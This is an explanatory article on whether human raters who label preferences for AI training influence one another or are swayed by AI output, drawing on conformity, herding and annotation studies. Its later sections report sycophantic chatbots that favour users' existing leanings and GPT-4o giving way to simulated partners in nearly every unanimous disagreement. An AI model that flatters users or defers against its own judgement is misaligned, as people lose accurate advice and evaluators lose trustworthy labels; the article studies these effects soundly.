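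Another set of participants also sat behind partitions, but Deutsch and Gerard told them that the five groups out of twenty with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. They made 12.5 errors on average, more than twice as many as participants who were not offered a prize. The group incentive made them less accurate, apparently because they felt that disagreeing would let the others down. Seven of the 15 mentioned a sense of obligation without being asked.

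Having participants write down their own answer before seeing the others' reduced errors much more than anonymity did. The average fell to between 1.4 and 2.5 errors, whether or not participants signed the sheet and handed it in. The reduction was smaller when they wrote on an erasable pad and wiped it after each trial. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people who wrote on paper felt publicly committed to their answer even when nobody was going to collect the sheet.

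Asch's conformity effect has held up well in replications. Franzen and Mader, in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's participants gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of the trials where the group did, and that 44 close replications averaged 25%. They repeated the experiment in Bern in 2021 with 210 students, each placed among five confederates. The error rate was 33%, but 25% among students who were paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer.

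Payment doesn't always reduce conformity. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier eyewitness identification experiment in which the chance of winning $20 for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. In another, 391 people answered trivia questions online while seeing the most popular answer, and they chose it more often when they could earn money by being right. Franzen and Mader regard the evidence as inconclusive, but much of it is what we would expect if people conform both to fit in and to be right. Payment gives people who know the correct answer a reason to disagree with a mistaken group, while copying the majority may be the best way for everyone else to earn the money. One study doesn't fit this pattern, because payment reduced conformity even though the task, predicting stock prices, wasn't easy.

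The Bern experiment also covered matters of opinion, which are closer to most preference labels. Franzen and Mader asked five general questions about Swiss politics, and the confederates answered either yes or no in unison. 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the confederates said yes, compared with 29% when the confederates said no. The difference averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions.

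That figure compares people whose group pushed them towards yes with people whose group pushed them towards no. Nobody answered the questions alone, so it isn't a rate of conformity like the 33% for lines. If the two pushes were equally strong, each moved about 19 people in 100 away from what they would otherwise have said. The questions were also somewhat vague, and many students may never have thought about them, so some of the answers may have been non-attitudes.

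Besides politeness and information, people can have a financial reason to agree. Banerjee mentions a model by other economists in which managers copy one another to convince an employer of their ability. Hung and Plott included a version of the urn game that rewarded people for conforming to others' reports. Someone paid this way has reason to predict what others will say, even if they learn nothing about the urn from it.

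### Songs, comments and paintings

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an influential experiment on taste, usually called Music Lab. *The Influence of Social Information and Presentation Interface on Aesthetic Evaluations* (Urano, Marjieh and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an artificial music market where visitors could listen to songs and download the ones they liked. When visitors could see how often others had downloaded each song, the gap between the most and least popular songs grew. It grew further when the page listed the songs in order of popularity.

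The researchers also ran separate copies of the market side by side. The same song could do well in one and poorly in another, because the first few downloads in each copy led to more downloads there. Quality still limited how much a song's success could vary. Songs that were popular with visitors who saw no download counts seldom flopped elsewhere, and unpopular ones seldom became hits. Luck mostly affected the songs in between.

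Downloads can only count in a song's favour, so Music Lab could not show what happens to negative opinions. In 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested both positive and negative influence by adding random upvotes and downvotes to comments on a social news site. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*, a false upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final score by 25% on average. Users corrected the score after a false downvote. The effect of the upvotes depended on the topic and on whether the opinions came from friends or enemies.

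Part of the increase came from turnout, because a manipulated score made people more likely to vote. The site's users tended to vote up, so extra turnout mostly added upvotes, which may explain some of the difference between the two directions of manipulation. The 32% figure therefore doesn't measure how many people changed their minds. Turnout can't have this effect when everyone has to judge every item, as paid raters normally do.

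Seeing what others think can also make people's judgements less varied. Jan Lorenz and three colleagues (2011) asked people to estimate quantities and then to revise their estimates after learning what others had said. The estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

Urano and colleagues studied ratings more like those in a reward-model dataset. Their 174 participants rated abstract paintings from one to five stars. Some saw the average of earlier participants' ratings, rounded to a whole star, and each new rating counted toward the average the next person saw. Others rated the same paintings without seeing an average. The researchers repeated this with four page layouts and measured how closely each rating followed the average of the earlier ones.

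| Layout | Correlation with earlier ratings, average shown | Correlation with earlier ratings, average hidden |
|---|---|---|
| One painting at a time, random order | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| One at a time, sorted by rating | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Ten on a page, random order | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Ten on a page, sorted by rating | 0.36 | 0.13 |

In all four layouts, ratings followed the earlier average more closely when participants could see it. The last column also varies by layout, even though those participants knew nothing about other people's ratings and always saw the paintings in random order. People agreed more when they had ten paintings to compare than when they saw one at a time. An analyst who saw only that ratings on a crowded page were similar might attribute the similarity to herding, when the layout was part of the cause.

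The influence was moderate. A painting's popularity among people who saw the average correlated strongly (between 0.71 and 0.84) with its popularity among people who did not. Only the first layout, which showed single paintings in random order, produced significantly greater inequality between paintings, as happened in Music Lab. Urano and colleagues point out that their chains had only 20 people each and that everyone had to rate every painting. Visitors to Music Lab could ignore songs with few downloads.

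Participants were not very good at noticing the influence. Of the 82 who saw other people's ratings, 39 said they had not taken them into account, yet their ratings followed the displayed average about as closely as those of participants who said they had used it. Some of the 39 may have been right, because people with similar tastes agree to some extent anyway. When ten unsorted paintings appeared on a page, the correlation between ratings and the average was 0.27 for those who denied any influence, hardly more than the 0.24 for people who had seen no average. When paintings appeared singly in random order, however, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.04, a difference that shared taste cannot explain.

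Urano and colleagues also estimated that people gave the displayed average a little over half the weight in every layout. A formula for combining noisy signals, which gives more weight to the less variable one, would have given it between 60% and 69%. As in the urn experiments, people seem to rely on others less than a statistician would advise. But the researchers could not observe what each person would have thought privately, and used the other group's ratings instead. Because those ratings don't reflect individual taste, the estimate probably overstates the displayed average's influence.

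A rating does not record a person's reasons. In *Selective social influence on aesthetic evaluations via natural language testimony*, Urano and Thompson had people write what they thought of photographs, in some cases after reading another person's evaluation. Those who had read one tended to write something closer to it, both in the details they mentioned and in how positive they were. People who had read the same evaluation mentioned more of the same details as each other, but they did not become more alike in sentiment. Their ratings of the photographs also varied no less than those of people who had read nothing.

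Reading the text apparently drew the raters' attention to certain features, which they then judged for themselves. This resembles the version of the cascade model in which people see each other's evidence instead of only their choices. It is also one way a constructed preference could form. The spread of the ratings alone would not have revealed this social influence.

### When visible votes help

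Many websites show vote counts, and it would be surprising if this only made their rankings worse. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, point out that most studies of this effect define quality as popularity among people who vote privately, so social influence can never improve on the private vote. They therefore chose to study teaching, where they could measure quality in another way.

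The experiment used two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art. In each, ten people answered questions and explained their answers. Other participants then voted for the explanations they found good. One group of 25 voted without seeing any counts. Three other groups of 25 saw how many votes each explanation had received so far, with the most popular at the top. New participants, about 100 for each voting group, then studied the two winning explanations for each question and took a test. Two more groups studied explanations picked by experts or at random.

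People who studied the winners of the visible votes reported learning significantly more than those who studied the winners of the hidden vote. Their average test score was also higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Outside professors who graded the explanations found no clear difference in quality between the two sets, and preferred the explanations that the experts had picked.

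The evidence for better selection thus rests mainly on how much people thought they had learned. There was also only one hidden vote per course. A hundred learners give a fairly precise estimate of how useful its winners were, but not of whether another 25 people voting in private would have picked better ones. The visible votes also differed from the hidden vote in two ways, because participants saw both the counts and a sorted list. Celis and colleagues leave open how the benefit came about. They mention herding towards good explanations, and also that some people may have voted strategically against the current ranking.

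A sorted list could plausibly help by saving effort. When there are many explanations to read, it makes sense to start with those that others liked, and good ones then collect votes sooner. A rater comparing two answers would not get this benefit, because they have to read both anyway.

Whether influence does harm also depends on the purpose of the vote. A teacher who wants useful explanations has no reason to mind if students copied each other to find them, but a researcher who wants to know what each student privately thought can't learn that from the votes, even if the chosen explanations are excellent.

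### What makes herding strong

Visible counts matter most when people can see several earlier votes and side with the majority. Hisakado and Mori (2018), in *Digital herders and phase transition in a voting model*, model a long line of voters choosing between a right and a wrong candidate. Some decide independently and are right with probability q. The rest, a share h of all voters, always copy the current majority. When the wrong candidate is ahead, only independents vote for the right one, and those votes make up a share (1 − h)q of new votes. If this share is less than half, which happens when h is greater than 1 − 1/(2q), the wrong candidate can stay ahead forever.

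With q = 0.7, the threshold is about 29% copiers, so a population can get stuck on the wrong answer even when 70% of people think for themselves and are usually right. Below the threshold, the right candidate always wins in the long run, and copiers add to the margin. Either of two changes to the model prevents lasting errors. The first lets copiers see at most the last two votes, because lasting errors require them to see at least three. The second has them copy in proportion, so that a candidate with 60% of the votes attracts 60% of the copiers. This slows the vote but doesn't change who wins.

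Real people are probably somewhere between the two kinds of copier. Many rating sites display an average, and people may adjust their own rating part of the way towards it. *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces* (Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis, 2025) shows that if some people are easier to influence than others, the average may not correct itself even with many ratings.

Suppose half of a film's audience privately think it deserves five stars and always give it five, while the other half think it deserves three but give a rating halfway between three and the displayed average. The mean of their private opinions is 4, but the displayed average settles at about 4.3 because the people who disliked the film partly defer to those who liked it. If both halves were equally easy to influence, it would settle at 4. If people's openness to influence also depends on the average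 they see, the average may be able to settle at several different values, and early ratings can determine which one it reaches.

People are more willing to follow others when they are unsure about quality. In one of their two series, Deutsch and Gerard removed the lines before anyone answered, so participants had to rely on memory. Participants who were face to face with the group averaged 4.1 errors in this series and 3.0 when the lines stayed in view. But people follow others under uncertainty only if they think the others know more. Deutsch and Gerard expected informational influence to weaken when a task looks equally hard for everyone, though they had no data on this.

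Early votes have the most influence because all later voters can see them, and in a cascade only the early votes contain private information. Herding can therefore be detected without knowing the right answer. If several groups vote separately on the same items, each starting with no votes, chance differences at the start should lead them to different favourites. This happened with songs in Music Lab, and Celis and colleagues ran three visible votes for each course to check for it. A single group's votes would not have revealed it, however many people took part.

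All these processes require people to learn about earlier choices before making their own. If a hundred people judge the same two answers at the same time, none of them can copy an earlier vote. They may still agree for a shared reason, such as a common guess about what their employer wants, but none of them becomes more confident in that guess by seeing others act on it.

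## Do the people who rate AI answers influence one another?

Researchers have compared people who saw others' ratings of songs, paintings and website comments with people who did not. No published experiment seems to have done this with people who rate AI answers. This is the main gap in the direct evidence, so we don't know how much seeing other raters' votes would change a preference label.

*Who Has the Final Say?* (Arlinghaus, Kenneweg and colleagues, 2025), one of the closest studies, gave GPT-4o a hiring decision and had simulated partners disagree with it. The model gave way to eight unanimous partners 99.9% of the time, and to a single partner in 40.2% of disagreements. Developers who use AI judges should therefore probably collect the judges' verdicts before showing them any human opinions, but we can infer little about people from this result. The evidence on human raters is mostly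 descriptions of how developers organise the work, plus a few agreement figures that developers published for other reasons.

### Separate screens, shared training

Paid raters usually cannot see one another's labels, which rules out a classical cascade. Their labels can still converge if they all learn the same idea of a good answer.

An early OpenAI project shows how thoroughly researchers can teach raters their own standards. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts. In earlier work, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were poor. The team therefore defined a good summary as one the researchers themselves judged good, and hired raters to apply that judgement on a larger scale.

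New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they learned straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. During the main work, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show raters the cases where they had disagreed. OpenAI fired the lowest performers. Raters discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, and some had video calls with researchers about disagreements.

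Most of this brings raters' judgements closer to the researchers' rather than to each other's. If the aim is to extend the researchers' judgement, as Coyne thinks it was both here and for InstructGPT, then it is a success when raters come to agree with the researchers. The chat room is different, because a confident rater could use it to spread a view that the researchers don't hold.

In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. This hints at how much discussion matters, and it is the nearest thing to a measurement of peer influence on judgements of AI text. However, these were researchers, not paid raters, and they didn't choose at random which comparisons to discuss. The high agreement also doesn't mean that anyone gave in, because discussion can reveal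 a mistake that one person had missed.

Other figures from the project suggest that the paid raters did not simply copy each other. A single label matched the researchers' choice 72% of the time, and the majority label of three raters matched it 77% of the time. If the three had copied one another, their majority would have matched no more often than a single label. If raters and researchers all judged independently, and each picked the more popular summary 83% of the time, any two of them would agree 72% of the time, and a majority of three raters would match a researcher 78% of the time, close to the actual 77%. This check can detect copying on individual comparisons, but not training that made one kind of summary more popular with everyone.

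Screening doesn't seem to have made raters especially uniform either. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same companies without screening them. The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The two groups may have judged different material, so this is only a rough comparison.

According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic largely let raters use their own intuitions about what was helpful. It selected them for how well they wrote in their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement. They agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's training and screening may explain part of the difference from its figures, but open-ended conversations are probably also harder to compare than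 short summaries. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied some 80% of Anthropic's data, so a habit that spread among them could have affected most of the labels.

Raters can often talk to each other. Anthropic's selected raters shared a Slack channel, which the company set up to hear about pay and other problems. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI often had a second rater comment in detail on the first one's work, and the first could respond. According to Fortune (2025), the "super-raters" who work on Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic have task leads and internal social channels, though the posts the article covers are about working conditions rather than AI answers.

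### A guessing game

Raters can herd without talking to each other if their pay depends on agreement. Suppose a platform pays 10 cents for each label, plus a 10-cent bonus if the label matches a randomly chosen peer's. A rater privately prefers A but expects 70% of peers to choose B. The rater can then expect to earn an average of 17 cents for choosing B but only 13 cents for choosing A, and so has a financial reason to choose B.

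| The rater reports | Pay if the peer chose A (30%) | Pay if the peer chose B (70%) | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cents | 10 cents | 13 cents |
| B | 10 cents | 20 cents | 17 cents |

By answering honestly, this rater loses 4 cents per label, almost a quarter of what they could earn. If the bonus depends on matching the majority of five peers, the loss rises to nearly 7 cents, because the majority will choose B about 84% of the time.

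A rater who prefers answer A and has no idea what others think would probably assume that they share this preference, and report A. A bonus for agreeing with other raters therefore mainly changes the labels of people who believe they are in the minority, whether or not they are. In the worst case, everyone privately prefers A but thinks that most others prefer B. They all report B and collect the bonus, which seems to confirm their belief about the others. Some payment rules are designed to remove this incentive by rewarding more than simple agreement.

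It is hard to know how common agreement-based pay is in AI work. Established ways to improve labels, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), include contracts that compare raters with one another and questions with known answers. But OpenAI paid its summary raters by the hour, so those who disagreed risked losing their jobs rather than lower pay.

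Dismissal is a realistic threat. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors lost their jobs, though for using AI to do the work and not for disagreeing. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, covers problems including loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics. Raters who don't know how their employer judges them have more reason to guess. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, a group prize more than doubled errors, which suggests that people respond to such incentives, although the participants could see the group's answers first.

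### Removing disagreement afterwards

Developers can also make labels agree after the raters have finished. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public dataset from NVIDIA, up to five people rated each sample, and the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most. They also removed ratings from people who consistently disagreed with others. These steps and other checks excluded about half of the ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a similar procedure in which three to five people independently rate how strongly they prefer one answer, and the researchers average the three closest ratings. They drop the sample if those three are more than 2 points apart.

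Keeping only the three most similar of five ratings produces agreement even when the raters don't influence one another. In a choice between A and B, at least three of any five votes match, so this rule would always give a unanimous result, even if all five people had tossed a coin. With graded ratings, the rule can also reverse the result. If three people prefer A by 1 point and two prefer B by 3, the average of all five favours B by 0.6 points, but the three closest ratings all favour A.

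Raters often disagree about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) counted the pairs where raters preferred different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. These pairs made up 24% of HelpSteer2 and 39% of MultiPref, a dataset with four raters for each pair. Some of this disagreement is surely carelessness, but some of it must be real differences in taste.

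Other recent projects also select for agreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because the raters, a small group of PhD students, reached no consensus. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on AI-generated images, selected both its raters and its training data for agreement. To become raters, applicants had to match at least 16 of 20 choices from a reference set judged by professional artists. Someone whose taste matches the reference 80% of the time would have a 63% chance of passing, compared with 24% for someone who matches it 70% of the time. The project then trained only on pairs where agreement among the 9 to 19 raters gave more than 95% confidence.

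Quality control doesn't have to penalize disagreement. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers removed more than 350 raters for failing attention tests or giving poor reasons for their choices, not for making unusual ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out raters who agreed less with the others did not improve their reward model, and that their attempts at filtering generally made it less accurate. This is some evidence that the unpopular labels contained useful information.

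### What practice does to raters

Raters might also converge just by doing the same work for weeks. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) tested how the work changes people, using a different kind of task. They had 25 people look for 20 persuasion techniques, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again.

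On average, participants kept only 65% of the techniques they had marked the first time. With practice alone, they became faster and more certain, but their agreement with one another barely rose (Krippendorff's alpha went from 0.319 to 0.327, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement rose slightly among the psychologists and communication experts, but not among the teachers, parents and adolescents.

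The later labels also seem to have been slightly better. When Markiewicz and colleagues gave a language model 30 labelled examples, it reproduced the majority labels on other texts a little more closely if the examples came from the second round (a similarity of 0.536, compared with 0.521 for the first). But the study had no comparison group that skipped the two weeks in between, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency. The organisers also held a question session after the first round but deliberately used none of the texts as examples, whereas OpenAI's summary raters received feedback on particular comparisons.

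To check for gradual change, OpenAI had raters compare summaries from the same two sources, a model and human writers, in most batches. How often they preferred each source stayed roughly constant over the project. This is evidence against a large shift in their overall taste, but the check could have missed smaller changes or changes that cancelled out.

### Labels made from upvotes

On forums, people can see what others chose. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments that answer the same question, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each comment has a public score equal to its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus one.

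Early comments tend to collect more votes simply because more people see them. SHP's creators therefore adopted a timing rule, explained in Hugging Face's *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*. They record A as preferred to B only if A has the higher score *despite* being the later comment. Suppose somebody posts B at nine o'clock and somebody else posts A at noon. If A ends up with 60 points and B with 40, the pair goes into the dataset. If B has 60 and A has 40, the creators leave the pair out, because B may owe its lead to the extra three hours. (One line of the description states the rule backwards, but the introduction and the data fields agree on this version. So does *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), which uses the dataset.)

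The rule corrects for a head start but not for the influence of the visible score. If A's first few readers happen to like it, later readers who see its high score may add to it, and this can push A past B. According to the description on Hugging Face, people who voted independently might have produced different labels, and nobody knows whether herding changes a user's preference temporarily or permanently.

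Judging roughly from the experiment with false upvotes on comments, where the average boost was 25%, herding could raise a comment that deserved 45 points to 56, above a rival with 50. A boost of that size would rarely reverse a pair in which one comment deserved twice the score of the other. SHP's creators recommend using only pairs with a large difference in score, and on the cooking forum this made predictions more accurate for most test pairs. This filter probably also removes many of the pairs that herding reversed, but strong herding could produce a large difference by itself.

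A model given only the question and the two comments can pick the preferred comment in 72.8% of SHP's test pairs, so the text clearly matters and herding doesn't decide everything. But the timing rule may have a side effect, because the preferred comment is always the later one, and its writer could read the earlier one and correct it or build on it.

*VPO* (2024) uses the size of SHP's scores, as well as their order, to calculate how strongly a model should prefer one answer during training, so votes that came from herding would make the preference look stronger. *WorldPM* (2025) collects answers from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora and treats the answer with more net votes as preferred. Unless something corrects for the age of the answers, this gives older answers the advantage that SHP's rule removes.

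### Blind votes on comparison sites

Comparison sites such as Arena hide the names of the two models until the visitor has voted. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site that works the same way and had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors don't need an account and get no payment, ranking or badge, so the site doesn't reward them for agreeing with anybody.

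Hiding the names mostly prevents visitors from voting for a famous brand, but it does not remove shared ideas of what a good answer looks like. Termignon and colleagues warn that voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident or full of emojis, and that some may not read both answers carefully. If many visitors like long answers, their votes look the same whether they each developed that taste on their own or picked it up from other people or chatbots.

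Raters who share ideas can still disagree. Zhao, Rush and Goyal tested this in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2025) by having four computer science students judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear guidelines and unlimited time, and judged qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately. Their agreement was mostly close to chance, with Fleiss' kappa between −0.12 and 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

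compar:IA also has a setting in which people do confer. Its educational workshops include group discussions of the models' answers, and more than 1,400 people have registered as potential facilitators. Someone who votes after such a discussion has heard other people's opinions, and because the site keeps only short-term session identifiers, it would be difficult to separate these votes from the rest.

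Careless and malicious votes are a different problem from herding. Zhao and colleagues took 55,000 votes from Arena and replaced 10% of them with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places in the ranking, one fell five and one stayed where it was. When they instead used 10% of the votes to promote a chosen model, one of the three rose from 36th to 29th. They also showed that a program could get past the site's bot detection and submit votes.

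None of these voters were following other people. Random clicks don't reflect anyone's opinion, and someone who promotes a particular model would do so whatever others chose. On a forum, a fake vote can set off herding because later readers see it in the score. Arena visitors see no tally for the answers in front of them, so the damage is limited to the fake votes themselves.

Manipulation and social influence also need different remedies. Limiting votes from one address can reduce manipulation, but it doesn't change tastes that thousands of honest visitors have picked up from one another. Arena also looks for users whose votes differ from past voting patterns. This may catch someone trying to manipulate the results, but it could also flag an honest person with unusual taste, and it would not flag someone who always votes with the majority.

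## Does seeing AI output change raters' judgements?

Raters who never see one another's votes may still all see output from the same AI model. A suggestion on the screen can change the label a rater gives an item, a conversation with a chatbot can change a person's opinion, and months of reading chatbot prose can change a person's taste. The evidence is strong for suggestions, mixed for conversations and mostly indirect for taste.

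### Suggestions on the screen

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested what happens when people review labels that a language model has proposed. Their 410 paid raters made more than 7,000 annotations of excerpts from recorded community discussions, mostly about health and vaccination in New York during the pandemic. The raters marked which themes each excerpt touched on, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Five raters labelled each excerpt separately, and a theme counted as present if at least three marked it.

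One group of raters saw only the excerpts. Three other groups also saw the themes GPT-4 had picked. The first of these saw them in a line of text headed "Suggested tags", the second saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw the suggested options highlighted in the form itself. The researchers then calculated the share of GPT-4's picks that the raters had also marked.

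| Raters who marked the theme | No suggestions | GPT-4's picks shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions. Highlighting raised unanimity the most, from 8% to 38%. Telling raters that the tags came from AI can't have made much difference to the majority's decisions, because all three groups were within six points of each other. Suggestions from a Llama model were somewhat less influential, with the majority marking 65% of them.

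Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions still seem to have paid attention to the task. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on an excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for raters without suggestions, although some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They passed simple comprehension checks about as often as the other raters and felt more confident in their answers.

A developer who looked only at agreement would have concluded that the suggestions improved the labels. Agreement is normally a sign of quality because people who judge separately are unlikely to agree by accident, but this reasoning fails once they have all seen the same suggestion. Suppose 100 raters are evenly split between answers A and B, so two raters picked at random agree half the time. If the screen shows that an AI prefers A, and 40 of B's 50 supporters switch, two random raters will agree 82% of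 the time, whether or not A is the better answer.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look better. Schroeder and colleagues graded its picks against the raters' majority labels using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and extra themes. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against the labels of raters who worked without help, and 0.79 against the labels of raters who saw its picks as text. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, although neither model had become better at the task.

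Some raters may have been right to follow the suggestions. A person considering 20 possible themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may point it out. By majority vote, unassisted raters found four excerpts in which somebody based a decision on data, while raters who saw GPT-4's picks as text found 19. Either number could be closer to the truth. The experiment would have needed some deliberately wrong suggestions to separate useful reminders from deference.

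Choosing between two answers differs from labelling themes. A rater can't overlook one of only two options, so suggestions might have less influence. But the answers can be long and technical, and following an AI's verdict is easier than checking them. It is therefore hard to guess from this experiment how large the effect on preference labels would be. The warning about evaluation is easier to apply to preference labels. If raters see an AI judge's verdicts while they work, their labels can't be used to measure how well that judge predicts human preferences.

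### Raters who consult a chatbot unasked

Removing AI suggestions from the rating page doesn't stop raters from using AI in another browser tab. The dismissals of OpenAI contractors that Cox reported show that some people use AI for this kind of work without permission. Estimates of how common this is come mainly from other online tasks.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded keystrokes, tab-switching and pasted text, and looked for signs that a participant had written at least one answer with AI. The share of participants who showed such signs was under 10% on Prolific and over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, so a developer's choice of recruitment platform for raters matters a great deal.

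When Xu and Malkin asked another group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had. But each group had only about 50 people, so the fall from a handful of suspected users to none could be due to chance. When they disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, data quality got worse.

These figures are for written answers, and the researchers couldn't be certain who had used AI. Clicking on the better of two answers takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters may be less tempted to use AI for it. But some rating tasks also ask for written reasons, and comparing two long pieces of code can be harder than giving an opinion about drones. Ordinary attention checks don't help much here, because language models can pass them.

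If many raters consult a chatbot, their labels are no longer independent, and this may be true even if they use different chatbots. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's picks matched Llama's (F1 score of 0.62) better than either model's matched the unassisted majority's.

### Conversations that change opinions

In an early experiment, published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues tested whether AI can change people's opinions as well as their text. About 1,500 people wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant, based on GPT-3 and set up to favour one side. These people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

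The survey matters most because text written with AI is poor evidence of what the writer thinks. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Those who let a chatbot generate much of the text were far more likely to submit an essay that took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so those who used it heavily may have had weaker opinions to begin with. They may also have had clear opinions that the chatbot's text left out. Similarly, when a rater has a chatbot write the reasons for a label, those reasons are poor evidence of what the rater thinks.

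Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed that a biased AI can also amplify a bias that people already have. Their participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and chose "more sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on these judgements chose it about 65% of the time. When new participants worked with this AI, their own rate rose from about 50% to 56%. They answered each time before seeing the AI's answer, so they had apparently picked up the bias themselves and were not just deferring to the AI.

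Jakesch's assistant and the face-judging AI both leaned the same way for everybody, whereas ordinary chatbots tend to be sycophantic and lean towards whatever the user already thinks. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that a sycophantic chatbot brought people with opposite views closer together. Of 249 researchers from several fields who were told the planned conditions, 82% had predicted that it would push people further apart.

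The 1,510 American participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger, how to invest savings, or how much to pay for coffee. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or discussed the question with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes before deciding.

The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned towards a higher figure chose one 0.11 standard deviations lower than those who had no chat, and people who leaned towards a lower figure chose one 0.10 higher. Without a chat, the two groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart, so the conversation closed roughly a fifth of the gap.

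Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a version instructed to help participants feel confident in their leaning. Supporting considerations then made up 77% of the total, and the narrowing almost disappeared. Sycophancy therefore influences people, but in the ordinary version the opposing considerations seem to have mattered more, perhaps because participants hadn't thought of them. The ordinary chats also reduced errors on questions with a correct answer, which suggests people learned from them.

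This result has mixed implications for preference labels. A rater who learns something from a chatbot may judge better, especially on factual questions. But if people with opposite leanings become more alike, their labels will reflect less of their original disagreement. It is unclear how far the result applies to matters of taste. The coffee question, one of the closest to plain taste, was the only one of the 30 where the chat seemed to push people apart (p = 0.054). With so many questions, one such result could easily be a coincidence.

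The chats also affected what participants thought others had chosen. After each decision, they guessed how many others had chosen a figure above a certain threshold, and could earn a bonus for a good guess. The guesses of people with opposite leanings were 0.11 standard deviations closer together after an ordinary chat. Conlon and Schwardmann take this as a sign that participants treated the chatbot as informative about other people's choices. Participants may instead have expected others to choose as they now did themselves.

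In either case, the conversation changed what people thought their peers preferred. A rater whose bonus depends on matching other raters might therefore start using a chatbot's opinion to guess theirs, even without seeing any of their votes.

People made all of these decisions straight after the chat, so the experiment could not detect lasting preference drift. It does show that they changed their minds about particular questions.

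### Words that spread

Lasting changes are easier to track in language than in taste, because people leave many records of how they speak and write. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had GPT models polish texts written by people and checked which words became more common. "Delve" was at or near the top. The researchers then looked for these words in podcasts, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They used only unscripted conversations, 824,634 episodes in all, because people can't paste a chatbot's words into spontaneous speech as they can into writing.

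A word can become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI. Yakura and colleagues therefore compared each word with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other words whose use had changed in the same way before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology podcasts containing "delve" was 44% higher than the control predicted. Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common and 8 less common. "Delve" also rose by 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts. It rose by only about 9% in a sample from all categories and fell slightly in sports podcasts.

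The rise of "delve" then reversed. In the last six months of the data, its use was 15% below the control in science and technology podcasts and 30% below it in business podcasts, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before. People may have started to avoid "delve" once they recognised it as a sign of AI writing. But OpenAI's newer models also use it much less, and Han (2026) points out in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that the two changes happened at about the same time, so the podcast data can't separate them. The drop below the old level suggests avoidance, although newer GPT models use the word less than people do.

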